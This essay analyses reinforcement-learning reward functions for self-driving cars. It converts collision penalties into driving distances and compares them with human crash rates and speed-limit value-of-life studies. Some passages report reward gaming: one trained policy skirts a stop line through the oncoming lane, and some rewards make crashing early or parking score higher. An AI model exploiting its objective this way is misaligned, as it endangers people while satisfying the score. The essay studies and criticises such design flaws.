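Even a successful drive in LeTS-Drive scores −31.42. If the car could stay parked and score 0, it would always score higher by doing so, so there is no break-even distance.

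Neither convention is obviously right, because a score of 0 fits a car that stays in the garage and a negative score fits one that sets out and then stays still. Knox and colleagues used both. For a highway reward, they included the option of not deploying the car and scored that as 0, since stopping on a highway would be unsafe. For LeTS-Drive, they counted the full 120 seconds, which gives a loss of 120 points. The car was never trained on that loss, because LeTS-Drive's developers discarded any run that reached the time limit.

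A parked car can also earn points. Toromanoff and colleagues' reward, as written out by Knox and colleagues, gives up to 1 point per step for matching a desired speed. When that speed is 30 km/h, a stationary car still gets a quarter of a point per step. Knox and colleagues assumed that the episode would end after ten seconds of standing still, so the parked car would earn 25 points, compared with 599 for driving 500 metres and crashing. If the car could stand still for four minutes, it would earn more than by driving and crashing. After eight minutes, it would earn more than by successfully driving 1 km.

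### Points added or taken away at every step

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change the best policy when drives differ in length, because longer drives receive the constant more times. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives the extreme case of an agent that loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. If the agent gains a point per step instead, its best policy is to avoid the goal.

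The same can happen with a crash. Suppose the car again drives at 10 metres per second on a 1 km route. It earns 1 point per metre and loses 600 points for a collision, which ends the drive. Another car is parked on the route for five minutes.

| Constant per step | Arrives (1,000 steps) | Crashes halfway (500 steps) | Stays parked (3,000 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 500 | −350 | −1,500 |
| 0 | 1,000 | −100 | 0 |
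| +1 | 2,000 | 400 | 3,000 |

With no constant added to the reward at each step, parking scores higher than crashing. Subtracting half a point per step makes crashing score higher than parking, and adding one point per step makes parking score higher than arriving. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) explains this by treating a finished episode as if it continued for ever with zero reward at each step. Ending the episode therefore lowers the score of a car that would have kept earning points and raises the score of one that would have kept losing them.

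A stuck car gains by crashing early if waiting would lose more points than the collision penalty. Chen and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.1 points every tenth of a second, so waiting out the 50-second limit loses 50 points, while a collision loses 10. Even with discounting, the wait loses about 29 points. Under the reward in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026), a stationary car loses at least 5 points per step because it is not moving at the target speed, so within 100 steps it has lost as much as the 500-point collision penalty.

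A single penalty for running out of time creates the same incentive. *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) subtracts 10 points for a timeout and 1 + v for a collision at v metres per second. Any collision below 9 metres per second (about 32 km/h) loses fewer points than a timeout, so a car that can't get past an obstacle scores higher by hitting it at walking pace than by waiting for time to run out.

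A constant positive reward at each step can be useful when only a crash can end the drive early. Jaeger and colleagues also trained on recorded traffic scenes that last 15 seconds even if the car finishes its route sooner. A car that had finished had nothing left to earn, and the trained cars drove aggressively and took less care to avoid collisions. The researchers then moved 60 of the 100 available points into a bonus for lasting the full 15 seconds, given as 0.4 points per step. Without discounting, a finished car that crashes five seconds before the end now loses about 20 points instead of 1. Parked and moving cars get the same bonus, so it doesn't reward standing still over driving.

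### What a paper has to publish

To calculate the rate, a reader needs more than the weights:

- every reward term with its units, including whether speed is in metres per second or km/h;
- the length of a time step, and how often the car makes a new decision if that differs;
- the discount factor and the interval to which it applies;
- every event that ends an episode, and whether the algorithm treats it as termination or truncation;
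- the time limit, and what a car that never moves scores;
- typical route lengths and speeds.

Knox and colleagues found only one of the ten papers thorough on these points, the one by Liang and colleagues. They wrote to the researchers behind the others but rarely learned whether a timeout counted as a real ending. The problem also occurs outside driving. *Learning to Locomote* (2020), which studies simulated walking robots, lists episode termination among the choices that affect the final policy and notes that researchers often leave it undocumented.

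Converting a per-step reward into a distance requires the length of a time step, which is sometimes unavailable. Min and colleagues' highway reward gives 1 point per step at 80 km/h and subtracts 10 for a collision, but the first author didn't know how much simulated time each step covered. Knox and colleagues assumed 30 steps per second, which makes the penalty equal to about 7 metres of driving. At 10 steps per second, it would be about 22 metres.

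## What published driving rewards imply

Knox and colleagues had to fill gaps like this one for most of the rewards in their audit. They collected every paper on learned driving they could find at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, plus a few from specialist autonomous driving venues, for a total of 19. They picked ten of these for close study and describe the choice as arbitrary. They scored nine of the ten, leaving out a highway task by Huegle and colleagues because collisions appear to be impossible in it.

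### A crash or a parked car

Under seven of the nine rewards, a car that drives normally and crashes halfway gets a higher return than a car that stays parked. Knox and colleagues treat this as a fault in the reward because they presume that anyone with a stake would prefer a parked car to a certain collision. They did not make this comparison for the nine papers outside the close study, but after reading those rewards, they expected a similar share to have the same fault.

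One of the seven rewards is from the racing game and has no collision penalty. Knox and colleagues mark it as an exception because a game doesn't have to meet road-safety standards. Without it, the count is six out of eight.

The remaining two rewards, the intersection reward by Isele and colleagues and LeTS-Drive's reward, break even at 0.11 km and 1.02 km per collision. Knox and colleagues compare the rewards with a drunk 16- or 17-year-old American driver, whose crash rate they estimate as 37 times the ordinary rate for that age group. A car could crash about 2,000 times as often as this teenager and still score higher under LeTS-Drive's reward by driving than by staying parked. None of the nine rewards requires a car to drive more safely than the drunk teenager to outscore a parked car.

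The comparison is rough because the human figures include only crashes reported to the police, while a simulator registers every contact, and because LeTS-Drive's figure applies to collisions at walking pace. But there would have to be about 2,000 unreported scrapes for every reported crash to close the gap.

### How many metres a collision offsets

The break-even test has no solution for the seven rewards, so it is little help in judging how badly they fail. The penalty-equivalent distance can be calculated for every reward with a collision penalty, which excludes the racing game. The following table uses the speeds and time steps that Knox and colleagues assumed. Dosovitskiy and colleagues published the earliest reward alongside the CARLA driving simulator. The others are by Toromanoff, Chen, Liang, Min and Wang, each with colleagues.

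| Reward | Assumed speed (km/h) | Points per metre | Collision penalty | Penalty-equivalent distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosovitskiy, 2017 | 60 | 1 | 0.00002 | 0.02 mm |
| Toromanoff, 2020 | 30 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.8 m |
| Chen, 2019 | 18 | 9.8 | 10 | 1.0 m |
| Liang, 2018 | 60 | 36 | 100 | 2.8 m |
| Min, 2019 | 80 | 1.35 | 10 | 7.4 m |
| Wang, 2020 | 60 | 0.45 | 50 | 111 m |

The figure of 0.02 mm depends on how the simulator measures damage. Dosovitskiy and colleagues' reward subtracts 0.00002 points per unit of damage, and Knox and colleagues assume that damage ranges from 0 to 1. If the scale reached 100,000, maximum damage would subtract 2 points, equivalent to 2 metres of driving. On the scale from 0 to 1, other terms in the reward can subtract far more than damage does. A car loses 2 points when it swerves completely into the other lane, so a swerve that leads to a crash offsets about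 2 metres of driving. The car loses another 3 points when it slows from 60 km/h to a standstill, whether it brakes for a red light or hits a wall.

The 2.8 metres for Liang and colleagues' reward also covers only the collision. Knox and colleagues assumed that the car spends a second in the opposite lane before it crashes, losing 100 points in each of ten time steps. Including those points raises the distance to 31 metres. The car also loses 100 points for each step in which it touches the pavement, so putting a wheel there for a second to avoid a pedestrian loses ten times as many points as hitting the pedestrian.

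Wang and colleagues' figure of 111 metres depends on the car's speed. In ordinary driving, their car earns nearly all its points for keeping its distance from other vehicles, at up to 7.5 points per second whether or not it is moving. On an open road, it earns back the 50-point crash penalty in a little under seven seconds, during which it travels 111 metres at 60 km/h or half that at 30 km/h. A parked car earns the same points for open space but loses many more for missing its target speed, and finishes with −3,711.

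Recalculating the returns for these six rewards from the stated assumptions reproduces the published numbers for all but one. For the reward from Min and colleagues, the recalculation gives 667 points for crashing halfway and 1,354 for arriving, while Knox and colleagues report 673.9 and 1,357.9. The difference does not change the ranking or the 7.4-metre figure.

Route length greatly affected LeTS-Drive's break-even distance, but it hardly affects the conclusion about these rewards. Under Min and colleagues' reward, a car scores lower than one that never set out only if it crashes within its first 7 metres. The distance is about 22 metres for Toromanoff and colleagues' reward and 31 metres for Liang and colleagues'.

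All six rewards end the drive at a collision, so the car also loses whatever it would have earned on the rest of the route. A crash halfway along a 1 km route loses it 500 metres' worth of points, far more than most of the penalties. The collision penalties therefore add little to the incentive to avoid crashes. Without the 1-point penalty in Toromanoff and colleagues' reward, the car would still have 600 points to lose instead of 601.

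Some collision penalties are also small compared with the points for going faster. Under Min and colleagues' reward, a car that follows another vehicle at 60 km/h for a kilometre, when it could have driven at 80, earns about 450 fewer points, equivalent to 45 collision penalties. Overtaking earns a further half point, minus a quarter point for the lane change.

### Tuning by trial and error

Nobody seems to have chosen these rates deliberately. All eight research teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, with little guidance available. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed ISO 26262 and SOTIF, the main safety standards for vehicle electronics and software, and found no definition of safety that a designer could turn into a reward. Comfort, progress and collisions also have no common unit, so a designer who wants a principled ratio has to find one elsewhere.

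Tuning the weights by trial and error catches gross failures. Knox and colleagues found no driving paper in which the car had learned something blatantly absurd, such as circling to collect progress points, and they suspect that tuning had already removed such cases. They object to this tuning because the designer adjusts the definition of the task to suit one attempt at solving it. The weights then depend on the learning algorithm, the simulator and the length of training, and a later comparison of algorithms will favour the one used for tuning.

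Training conditions could mislead a designer about the collision penalty. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) reports tests of policies trained by self-play, in which copies of one policy drive all the learning cars. Without human data, a policy trained on 10 maps collided in 46.6% of tests among rule-based traffic, and one trained on 50,000 maps collided in 7.6%. A designer working with 10 maps might respond to the 46.6% collision rate by raising the penalty, when the policy mostly needed more varied training.

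Knox and colleagues accept tuning in two situations. A designer may change the reward if watching the car drive has changed their mind about what good driving is. A designer may also tune reward shaping, the extra rewards or penalties that guide learning, as long as it stays separate from the reward that defines the task. At least 13 of the 19 papers used shaping, for example by penalising lane changes or distance from the lane's centre. Eight of those were among the ten papers studied closely, and none of the eight explained which terms defined the task and which were shaping. A reader therefore can't tell whether a low collision penalty is the designer's view of crashes or a temporary aid to learning.

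Most of the eight papers also evaluated their trained cars on measures other than the return. When one of these cars crashes often, the published results don't show whether it learned the reward well.

### Newer rewards that pay for distance

The audit covers papers up to about 2020, and the field has grown since. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* draws on around 100 papers that use one simulator, CARLA. The rewards from 2025 and 2026 below are a few prominent or instructive examples, so they can't show what is typical.

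Collision penalties are easiest to convert into metres when the reward is based on distance travelled. The penalty equals the reward for driving 10 metres in the reward by Jaeger and colleagues, and 5 metres under MetaDrive's defaults. With MetaDrive's defaults, a car that crashes halfway along a 300-metre route loses 150 points for the distance it doesn't cover, 10 for not arriving and 5 for the collision, so the collision penalty is 3% of the total loss.

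The default rewards in highway-env lie between 0 and 1 at every decision, so whatever the collision weight, the step in which the car crashes can score at most 1 point less than a perfect step. If the car makes one decision per second at 30 metres per second, the collision penalty can't exceed the reward for 30 metres of perfect driving. The rest of the loss comes from ending the episode, which forfeits up to 30 points if 30 decisions remain.

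*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) gives a car 0.25 points for each waypoint it reaches along its route. A car at the speed limit reaches one about every five seconds. A collision at v metres per second loses C × (1 + 0.1v) points, where C is a weight between 0 and 1. If the speed limit is 10 metres per second, waypoints are about 50 metres apart. A collision at that speed, with the highest weight, loses 2 points, which equals the reward for eight waypoints, or about 400 metres of driving. Counting the small bonuses for moving and for keeping to the lane reduces the distance to roughly 360 metres.

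### Newer rewards that pay for arriving

Many recent rewards give points mainly for reaching a goal, so the penalty for a crash is most naturally measured in trips. Cornelisse and colleagues give 1 point for reaching the goal and subtract 0.75 each time the car collides or leaves the road. Three arrivals therefore offset four collisions, and a car that collides or leaves the road twice on the way to its goal finishes with −0.5. Their scenarios come from nine-second recordings of real traffic in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Drives in tests based on this dataset are usually shorter than 100 metres, so the penalty usually equals less than 75 metres of driving.

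The ethics-aware design from 2025 gives 25 points for an arrival and deducts 10 for hitting a vehicle or 15 for hitting a person. If the smaller terms cancel out, two arrivals offset five collisions with vehicles, and three arrivals offset five collisions with people. If a parked car also scores zero, a car that hit a pedestrian on 60% of its trips and arrived on the other 40% would score higher than one that never moved.

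Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, penalise collisions more heavily. They vary the weights at random during training, then fix them at a setting they call a "careful driver". At that setting, reaching the goal earns 1 point and a collision loses 3 points plus 0.1 for each metre per second of speed. A crash at 10 metres per second loses 4 points, which is what four arrivals earn. An episode lasts at most 20 seconds, so a trip at that speed covers at most 200 metres, and four trips cover at most 800 metres. The simulator also stops the car where it crashed, so it usually misses the goal.

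This reward shows why trips and metres need separate treatment. Apart from the goal, the main reward for steady driving is 0.0025 points per second for moving. Over a 20-second trip, the car earns 0.05 points for moving and 1 point for arriving, so almost all of its reward for ordinary driving comes from the goal. The 800-metre estimate is therefore better than the 16 km found by dividing the 4-point penalty by the reward for moving alone, assuming a speed of 10 metres per second.

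Reusing a goal reward on longer routes also increases how many kilometres of driving a collision offsets, even if the weights stay the same. With 10 km journeys, a collision would offset 40 km of driving instead of 800 metres.

The next table compares the newer rewards. It excludes any reward lost because the drive ends, and uses a speed of 10 metres per second where the penalty depends on speed. The "normal" driver from *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* is one of three driving styles in that benchmark.

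| Reward | Points for progress | Collision penalty | Progress that offsets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive defaults | 1 per metre | 5 | 5 m |
| Jaeger and colleagues | 0.1 per metre | 1 | 10 m |
| Sisask and colleagues, highest weight | 0.25 per waypoint | 2 | 8 waypoints (about 400 m) |
| Ethics-aware design, vehicle | 25 per trip | 10 | 0.4 trips |
| Ethics-aware design, pedestrian | 25 per trip | 15 | 0.6 trips |
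| Cornelisse and colleagues | 1 per trip | 0.75 | 0.75 trips |
| *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, normal driver | 1 per trip | 4 | 4 trips |
| Rowe and colleagues | 1 per trip | 4 | 4 trips |

Several of these penalties are larger than most in the audit, but on the short routes used in training, each is still equivalent to less than a kilometre of driving.

The reward by Rowe and colleagues also deducts 0.05 points for every 0.3-second step in which the car brakes harder than 3 metres per second squared. Two seconds of such braking loses about 0.35 points, while a crash at 10 metres per second loses about 5, including the points lost by not reaching the goal. Braking this hard for two seconds therefore raises the expected reward only if it lowers the chance of a collision by more than about 7 percentage points. A further penalty for jerky movement raises that threshold.

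### Rewards with a random collision weight

Some recent systems have no single exchange rate. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple on 1.6 billion km of driving in a simulator called GIGAFLOW. Every simulated road user gets its own randomly drawn weights for reaching its goal, avoiding collisions, keeping to the lane and obeying signals. The network receives these weights as an input, so one network learns a range of driving styles. Some of its drivers are cautious, others tend to run red lights, and a few drive against traffic.

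The random weights produce varied drivers on the simulated roads, and each car has to cope with others whose weights it can't see. After training, the operator picks the weights for the car under test and so sets the rate that guides its driving, although the network can only have learned rates from the range used in training.

Sisask and colleagues followed the same scheme and drew C evenly between 0 and 1. At 10 metres per second, the collision penalty for their simulated drivers is worth between 0 and about 400 metres of driving, with an average of about 200. The total loss from a crash jumps at the middle of the range, because a collision ends the drive only when C is 0.5 or more. A driver with C at 0.49 loses 0.98 points and carries on, while one with C at 0.5 loses 1 point plus the points for any remaining waypoints, up to 2 points for eight waypoints. The researchers set C to 1 for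 the tests.

A large change to the collision weight after training can have a fairly small effect on collisions. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* trained a network of this kind and then lowered the normal driver's collision coefficient from 3 to 0.3. The share of scenarios in which the driver caused a collision rose from 3.7% to 4.9%. Part of the reason is that the total loss from a crash at 10 metres per second fell only from 5 points to 2.3. The penalty still included 0.1 points for each metre per second of speed, and a crash still removed the car before it could earn the one point for reaching its goal.

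The normal driver also loses 0.1 points at every step in which it is less than three seconds from hitting the vehicle ahead. Removing this penalty raised the collision rate by 1.1 percentage points, almost as much as the 1.2-point rise from cutting the collision coefficient tenfold. The benchmark's "cautious" driver has the same collision coefficient as the normal one and differs mainly in its lower speed limit, longer safety margin and larger penalties for rough driving.

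### Scores that multiply instead of adding

Benchmarks often multiply a measure of progress by a penalty factor instead of adding points for progress to penalties for crashes. The CARLA Leaderboard, a public ranking of driving programs, multiplies the share of the route that a car completes by a factor that starts at 1 and shrinks with each infraction. NAVSIM, a benchmark built from recorded drives, multiplies its measures of progress and comfort by a factor that falls when the car causes a collision. Such a score seems to rule out trading crashes for progress, because a drive whose factor is zero scores zero however far the car goes.

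The trade-off returns when the benchmark averages scores over many routes. If a collision multiplies a route's score by 0.6, a car that completes the route with one collision scores 60 instead of 100. It can make up the lost 40 points by completing 90% of another route instead of 50%. If the routes are 2 km long, the collision offsets 800 metres of driving.

A collision takes away fewer points when the car's score is already low. A second collision on the first route lowers the score from 60 to 36, a loss of 24 points, and a third lowers it by about 14 more. A collision on a route that the car only half completes lowers the score by 20 points.

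Even if a crash multiplies a scenario's score by zero, the trade-off is finite when scores are averaged across scenarios. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives a scenario zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal, and otherwise up to 1 for smooth, well-placed driving. The final score is the average over 1,000 scenarios, so one extra arrival of ordinary quality offsets one arrival lost to a crash. A crash doesn't lower the score if the car would have missed its goal anyway.

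The benchmark's own results show the effect. In its harder set of scenarios, where the other cars replay recorded human driving, a cautious rule-based planner caused a collision in 3.1% of scenarios and reached the goal in 21.2%. A policy trained by reinforcement learning caused a collision in 21.2% and reached the goal in 63.7%. The learned policy scored 39.7 out of 100 and the rule-based planner 20.7. The learned policy therefore scored nearly twice as high with almost seven times as many collisions, and it reached the goal about 2.3 more times for each extra collision. Some of these collisions are harder to avoid than they would be in real traffic because the recorded cars can't react, but all collisions count equally in the score.

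Infractions also trade off against each other. Sisask and colleagues tested two networks on CARLA Leaderboard routes. On average, their Transformer completed 84% of a route and their simpler Deep Sets network 56%, and the Transformer hit other vehicles about one eighth as often. Yet the two scored 29 and 30, largely because the Transformer had almost twice as many red-light violations. The researchers watched 110 of these violations and estimated that in 84% of them the light changed after the car had crossed the stop line.

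The trade-off also differs between benchmarks. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues point out that CARLA penalises running a red light nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan does not penalise it and strongly rewards progress, so running a red light can raise the nuPlan score.

### Training signals or driving policies

Researchers can fairly reply that they never meant these weights for cars on public roads. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, and a mild crash penalty makes it easier for an untrained policy to learn to move at all. A trained policy may also drive far more safely than its reward requires.

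A car can learn to crash rarely even when the penalty for a collision is small relative to the reward for arriving. Under the reward used by Cornelisse and colleagues, three arrivals offset four collisions, but in 10,000 unfamiliar scenarios their cars reached the goal 99.8% of the time and only 0.44% collided. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues report more than 3 million km between incidents in simulation. They also examined all 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios based on Waymo's recordings and judged only five to be avoidable and their car's fault. Under any positive collision penalty, arriving without a crash scores higher than arriving with one, so a skilled car gains nothing by crashing when it can reach its goal safely. The relative weights of arrivals and collisions affect its driving only when safety and progress conflict.

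How often they conflict depends on the traffic. The learned policy in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* caused a collision in 0.5% of the harder scenarios when driving among copies of itself. The rate reached the 21.2% mentioned above when the same policy, with the same reward, drove among recorded human drivers. Unfamiliar traffic accounts for much of the increase, as does the recorded drivers' inability to react. Still, a low collision rate in self-play is weak evidence that a low penalty would be harmless elsewhere. *SPACeR* (2025) says the difference between self-play and human driving is one of the main obstacles to real-world use, because a policy that maximises reward may be unpredictable to the people around it.

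The defence holds fully for some work. Cornelisse and colleagues build simulated road users for testing other driving systems, and they want to control how often these users crash, since a test of emergency braking needs some bad drivers. The defence also holds for the aggressive drivers in GIGAFLOW's traffic and for researchers who only want to compare two learning algorithms on a common task.

It is weaker when the trained policy is meant for a real vehicle. Sisask and colleagues trained their policy on a map of Tartu, Estonia, because they intend to run it on a real car there. Their tests also show how literally a policy can learn a reward. The simulator penalised cars for crossing a stop line at a red light, but the line covered only the lane entering the intersection. In 16% of the red-light violations they reviewed, the car had driven around the end of the line through the oncoming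 lane.

Rowe and colleagues link the reward more directly to a car's sensors. They train a "teacher" policy on the randomly varied weights, then train a second network, which sees camera-like images, to copy the teacher's trajectories. To adapt this network to real sensor data, they retrain only the part that interprets images, so the part that plans the path keeps whatever trade-offs it learned in simulation. They have tested the result on benchmarks made from real sensor data, not on public roads.

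Companies can add a safety check that is separate from the learned policy. PlusAI (2026), which develops self-driving trucks, describes a layer that screens the learned planner's candidate paths for collisions and other basic constraints before the truck follows one. Such a layer can reject a path that leads straight into another vehicle, even if the penalty for crashing was small in training. The paths that pass may still differ in risk and progress, so the layer can't remove the trade-off between the two.

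The hybrid planner in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* gives some idea of how much a check can reduce collisions. It uses a rule-based planner unless all 15 of that planner's proposals would hit something, leave the road or make no progress. In those situations, where the collision penalty matters most, it turns to the learned policy, whose reward has a collision coefficient of 0.5 against 1 point for the goal. It simulates the policy's eight most likely actions for one second before choosing one. In the harder scenarios with rule-based traffic, this reduced the share with an at-fault collision from 4.0% for the learned policy alone to 0.8%. With recorded human traffic, the share fell from 21.2% to 11.5%, still well above the rule-based planner's 3.1%.

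## How people and governments trade travel against crashes

A collision penalty worth 5 or 400 metres of driving looks low, but judging how low requires a human figure. Knox and colleagues used the distance American drivers cover between crashes. That distance is easy to look up, but it mostly reflects how well people drive, not how much risk they would accept. Choices in which people gave up some safety to save time, such as raising a speed limit, come closer to showing how much risk they would accept for faster travel.

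### The drunk teenager, recalculated

Knox and colleagues took their human crash rates from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Rates of Motor Vehicle Crashes, Injuries, and Deaths* (2017), which covers US drivers of cars, vans, pickups and SUVs in 2014 and 2015. The rates include every police-reported crash, regardless of fault, and count a crash between two cars once for each driver. Drivers aged 16 and 17 had 1,432 crashes per 100 million miles, or one every 112,000 km. With the 37-fold risk that Knox and colleagues use for a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more, a drunk teenager would crash about once every 3,040 km.

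LeTS-Drive's reward breaks even at 1.02 km per collision, compared with the drunk teenager's 3,040 km. A car could therefore crash about 3,000 times as often as the teenager and still break even. Knox and colleagues put the ratio at 2,000. Dividing the teenager's distance in miles by the reward's in kilometres would give their figure after rounding. The ratio is about 28,000 for the reward by Isele and colleagues, which breaks even at 0.11 km.

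They also name drivers in their fifties as the safest group. In the AAA Foundation's data, drivers in their sixties crash less often, once every 668,000 km compared with once every 511,000 km for drivers in their fifties.

The US road safety agency estimates that police reports miss 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. With both corrections, the sober teenager crashes about every 50,000 km, and the ratio for LeTS-Drive falls from 3,000 to about 1,300. The 37-fold multiplier may also be a little too high here, because the teenage average already includes some drunk drivers.

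### Current rates for people and driverless cars

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, publishes its crash record alongside a benchmark for human drivers. By June 2026 its cars had covered 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. The following table converts its rates into kilometres and adds the AAA Foundation's national figures.

| Drivers | Crashes counted | Distance per crash |
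|---|---|---|
| US, aged 16–17 | All police-reported | 112,000 km |
| US, aged 50–59 | All police-reported | 511,000 km |
| US, aged 60–69 | All police-reported | 668,000 km |
| Human benchmark | Any reported injury | 427,000 km |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 2.4 million km |
| Human benchmark | Airbag opens in any vehicle | 1.0 million km |
| Waymo | Airbag opens in any vehicle | 5.5 million km |
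| Human benchmark | Serious injury or death | 7.7 million km |
| Waymo | Serious injury or death | About 145 million km |

All of these counts include crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo's human benchmark covers passenger vehicles in the same cities, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most. Only the injury benchmark, of the three, includes an allowance for crashes that police reports miss, which make up 32% of injury crashes. Without that allowance, the human rate would be one injury crash every 628,000 km, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to about 74%.

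The last row is based on about three crashes, so the true distance could easily be 50 million km. Deaths are rarer still. According to Wikipedia's *Motor vehicle fatality rate in U.S. by year*, Americans had 1.27 road deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, or one every 127 million km. At that rate, we would expect three or four deaths over Waymo's total distance, too few for a precise comparison. Quartz (2026) also reports that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads mapped in advance.

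An independent study covered in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) found a somewhat smaller advantage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, or one every 1.26 million km. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, or one every 396,000 km.

Driverless operators must report contacts to the US government, however slight, and the list of these reports is the nearest real-world equivalent to a simulator's collision count. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of the Waymo collisions on that list changed every vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph.

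The human crash rate also depends heavily on place. Waymo's benchmark is one injury crash every 240,000 km for San Francisco and one every 825,000 km for Phoenix. The rate varies with the driver's age too. Drivers aged 80 and over have less than a third of teenagers' crash rate, but slightly more fatal crashes per mile. The AAA Foundation and IIHS's *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) both attribute this to older people's greater risk of dying once a crash happens. A designer who wants to match the human rate therefore has to specify the drivers, the roads and the type of crash.

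### Why a crash rate is not a preference

Someone who crashes once every 500,000 km and keeps driving values that much travel at least as much as avoiding one crash. The same person might keep driving even if the roads got worse and they crashed every 50,000 km. The crash rate alone therefore gives only an upper limit on the break-even distance, which is the number of kilometres worth exactly one crash to that person.

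A trip that somebody refuses to make gives the lower end of the range. Knox and colleagues point out that people sometimes stay at home in severe weather. If the same driver expects a crash every 5,000 km on an icy morning and stays at home, the break-even distance for that trip is above 5,000 km. This still leaves a hundredfold range, and the answer would change for a trip to a hospital instead of a shop.

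Knox and colleagues read the law in a similar way. American society lets 16-year-olds drive, though they crash about once every 112,000 km, and forbids drunk driving, which for a teenager leads to a crash about once every 3,040 km. Society's break-even distance should then lie between these two figures. Knox and colleagues call them "very rough bounds", and both are open to doubt. A drunk person can usually get home by taxi, so the ban reflects a choice between drunk driving and other ways of travelling, not between drunk driving and not travelling. Teenagers need practice to become better drivers, so a state may tolerate a crash rate from them that it would not accept permanently.

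Setting a reward's break-even distance equal to the average human distance between crashes would be a mistake, because a car that drove as safely as the average person would then score the same as a parked one. Most people think ordinary driving is worth much more than not driving.

Driverless fleets raise the same problem. Waymo's cars travel 2.4 million km between injury crashes, but this doesn't show that the company would suspend its service if that distance fell to 1 million km.

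Crash rates are also relevant only to the decision whether to drive. To find out how much extra risk people accept when driving, we need a case in which they accepted more crashes in return for faster travel, and in which somebody measured both.

### What American states accepted for a higher speed limit

In 1974 Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 mph (89 km/h) to save fuel. In 1987 it allowed the states to raise the limit to 65 mph (105 km/h), only on rural interstate highways, and forty states did so at once. The economists Ashenfelter and Greenstone (2002), in *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, treated each state's decision to raise the limit as accepting more deaths in exchange for shorter travel times.

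In *Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (2004), Ashenfelter and Greenstone measured the effect of speed on deaths using only the change in speed that came from the new limit, a method called instrumental variables. A plain comparison of fast and slow roads shows almost no relation between speed and deaths, because drivers slow down when bad weather or roadworks make the road dangerous, which hides the effect of speed. Ashenfelter and Greenstone compared rural interstates with urban interstates and other main rural roads, which had to stay at 55 mph, and with roads in seven states that kept the old limit. Their data run from 1982 to 1993 and include the 21 states that raised the limit and had usable speed records.

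From 1982 to 1986, vehicles spent 6.122 billion hours on rural interstates in the states that later raised the speed limit, and 5,187 people died there. The higher limit raised speeds by about 3.5% and deaths by about 35%. Over those five years, changes of that size would have saved 214 million hours and caused 1,815 more deaths. This rough calculation gives 118,000 hours saved per additional death. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's full estimates range from about 117,000 to 133,000, with a main figure of 125,000. At the average wage of $12.33 an hour, those 125,000 hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 prices.

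Before the change, there were 1.18 million hours of travel on these roads for each death, nearly ten times the number of hours saved per additional death. This average would have been a very poor guide to how many additional deaths the states accepted in exchange for more speed.

The 125,000 hours per death are an upper bound on the states' rate, because a state willing to settle for 60,000 would also have accepted 125,000. In their 2002 paper, Ashenfelter and Greenstone tried to estimate the actual rate by looking at which states accepted and which refused. Their estimates were mostly below $1.54 million, but had very wide margins of error.

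Treating the figure as a measure of voters' wishes also requires assuming that legislators knew roughly what they were trading and acted for a voter somewhere near the middle. Ashenfelter and Greenstone find both assumptions plausible because a widely distributed report in 1984 had set out the evidence on speed and deaths, and no state reversed its decision. After Congress dropped the national limit in 1995, most states kept their higher limits or raised them again. By the end of 1997, only three still had a 55 mph limit on rural interstates.

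The estimates for single states are much less reliable. They run from minus $1.12 million per death in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and chance could account for the whole spread. The weighted average of all 21 is $1.14 million, but only three are statistically significant, and those average $2.31 million. If each state had been studied separately and journals had published only the significant results, the published average would have been about twice that of the full set. Ashenfelter and Greenstone suspect that the same bias affects other published values of a statistical life, which is a concern for anyone who plans to use one in a reward.

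### Counting more than deaths

The 125,000 hours are hours of vehicle travel. At an average of about 1.7 people per vehicle, they come to 212,000 hours of people's time. Van Benthem (2015), in *What is the optimal speed limit on freeways?*, counted people's time and studied California, Oregon and Washington in finer detail, comparing similar roads within each state. Raising the limit by 10 mph increased actual speeds by only 3 to 4 mph, but caused 9–15% more crashes and 34–60% more fatal crashes. It also increased air pollution near the roads.

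Van Benthem estimated the highest value a government could place on preventing a death and still gain from raising the speed limit in 1987. This maximum falls as the government counts more of the harm. Dividing each value by the study's after-tax hourly wage of $15.37 converts it into hours.

| Costs included | Highest value of a death (2006 dollars) | Hours of people's time |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in crashes | $5.08 million | 331,000 |
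| Also injuries and damage | $3.70 million | 241,000 |
| Also fuel and climate | $2.78 million | 181,000 |
| Also harm to infants and fetuses from pollution | $1.96 million | 128,000 |
| Also harm to adults from pollution | $0.87 million | 57,000 |
| Driver's own costs only | $6.02 million | 392,000 |

In the first row, 331,000 is the time saved per additional death, and the wage cancels out. It exceeds the 212,000 from Ashenfelter and Greenstone partly because the states differ, since their separate estimates for California and Oregon are also well above their average. In the rows that include other costs, the wage determines how many of the saved hours are needed to cover hospital bills and petrol. With the US transport department's lower values for travel time, the highest justifiable value of a death drops to $0.08 million.

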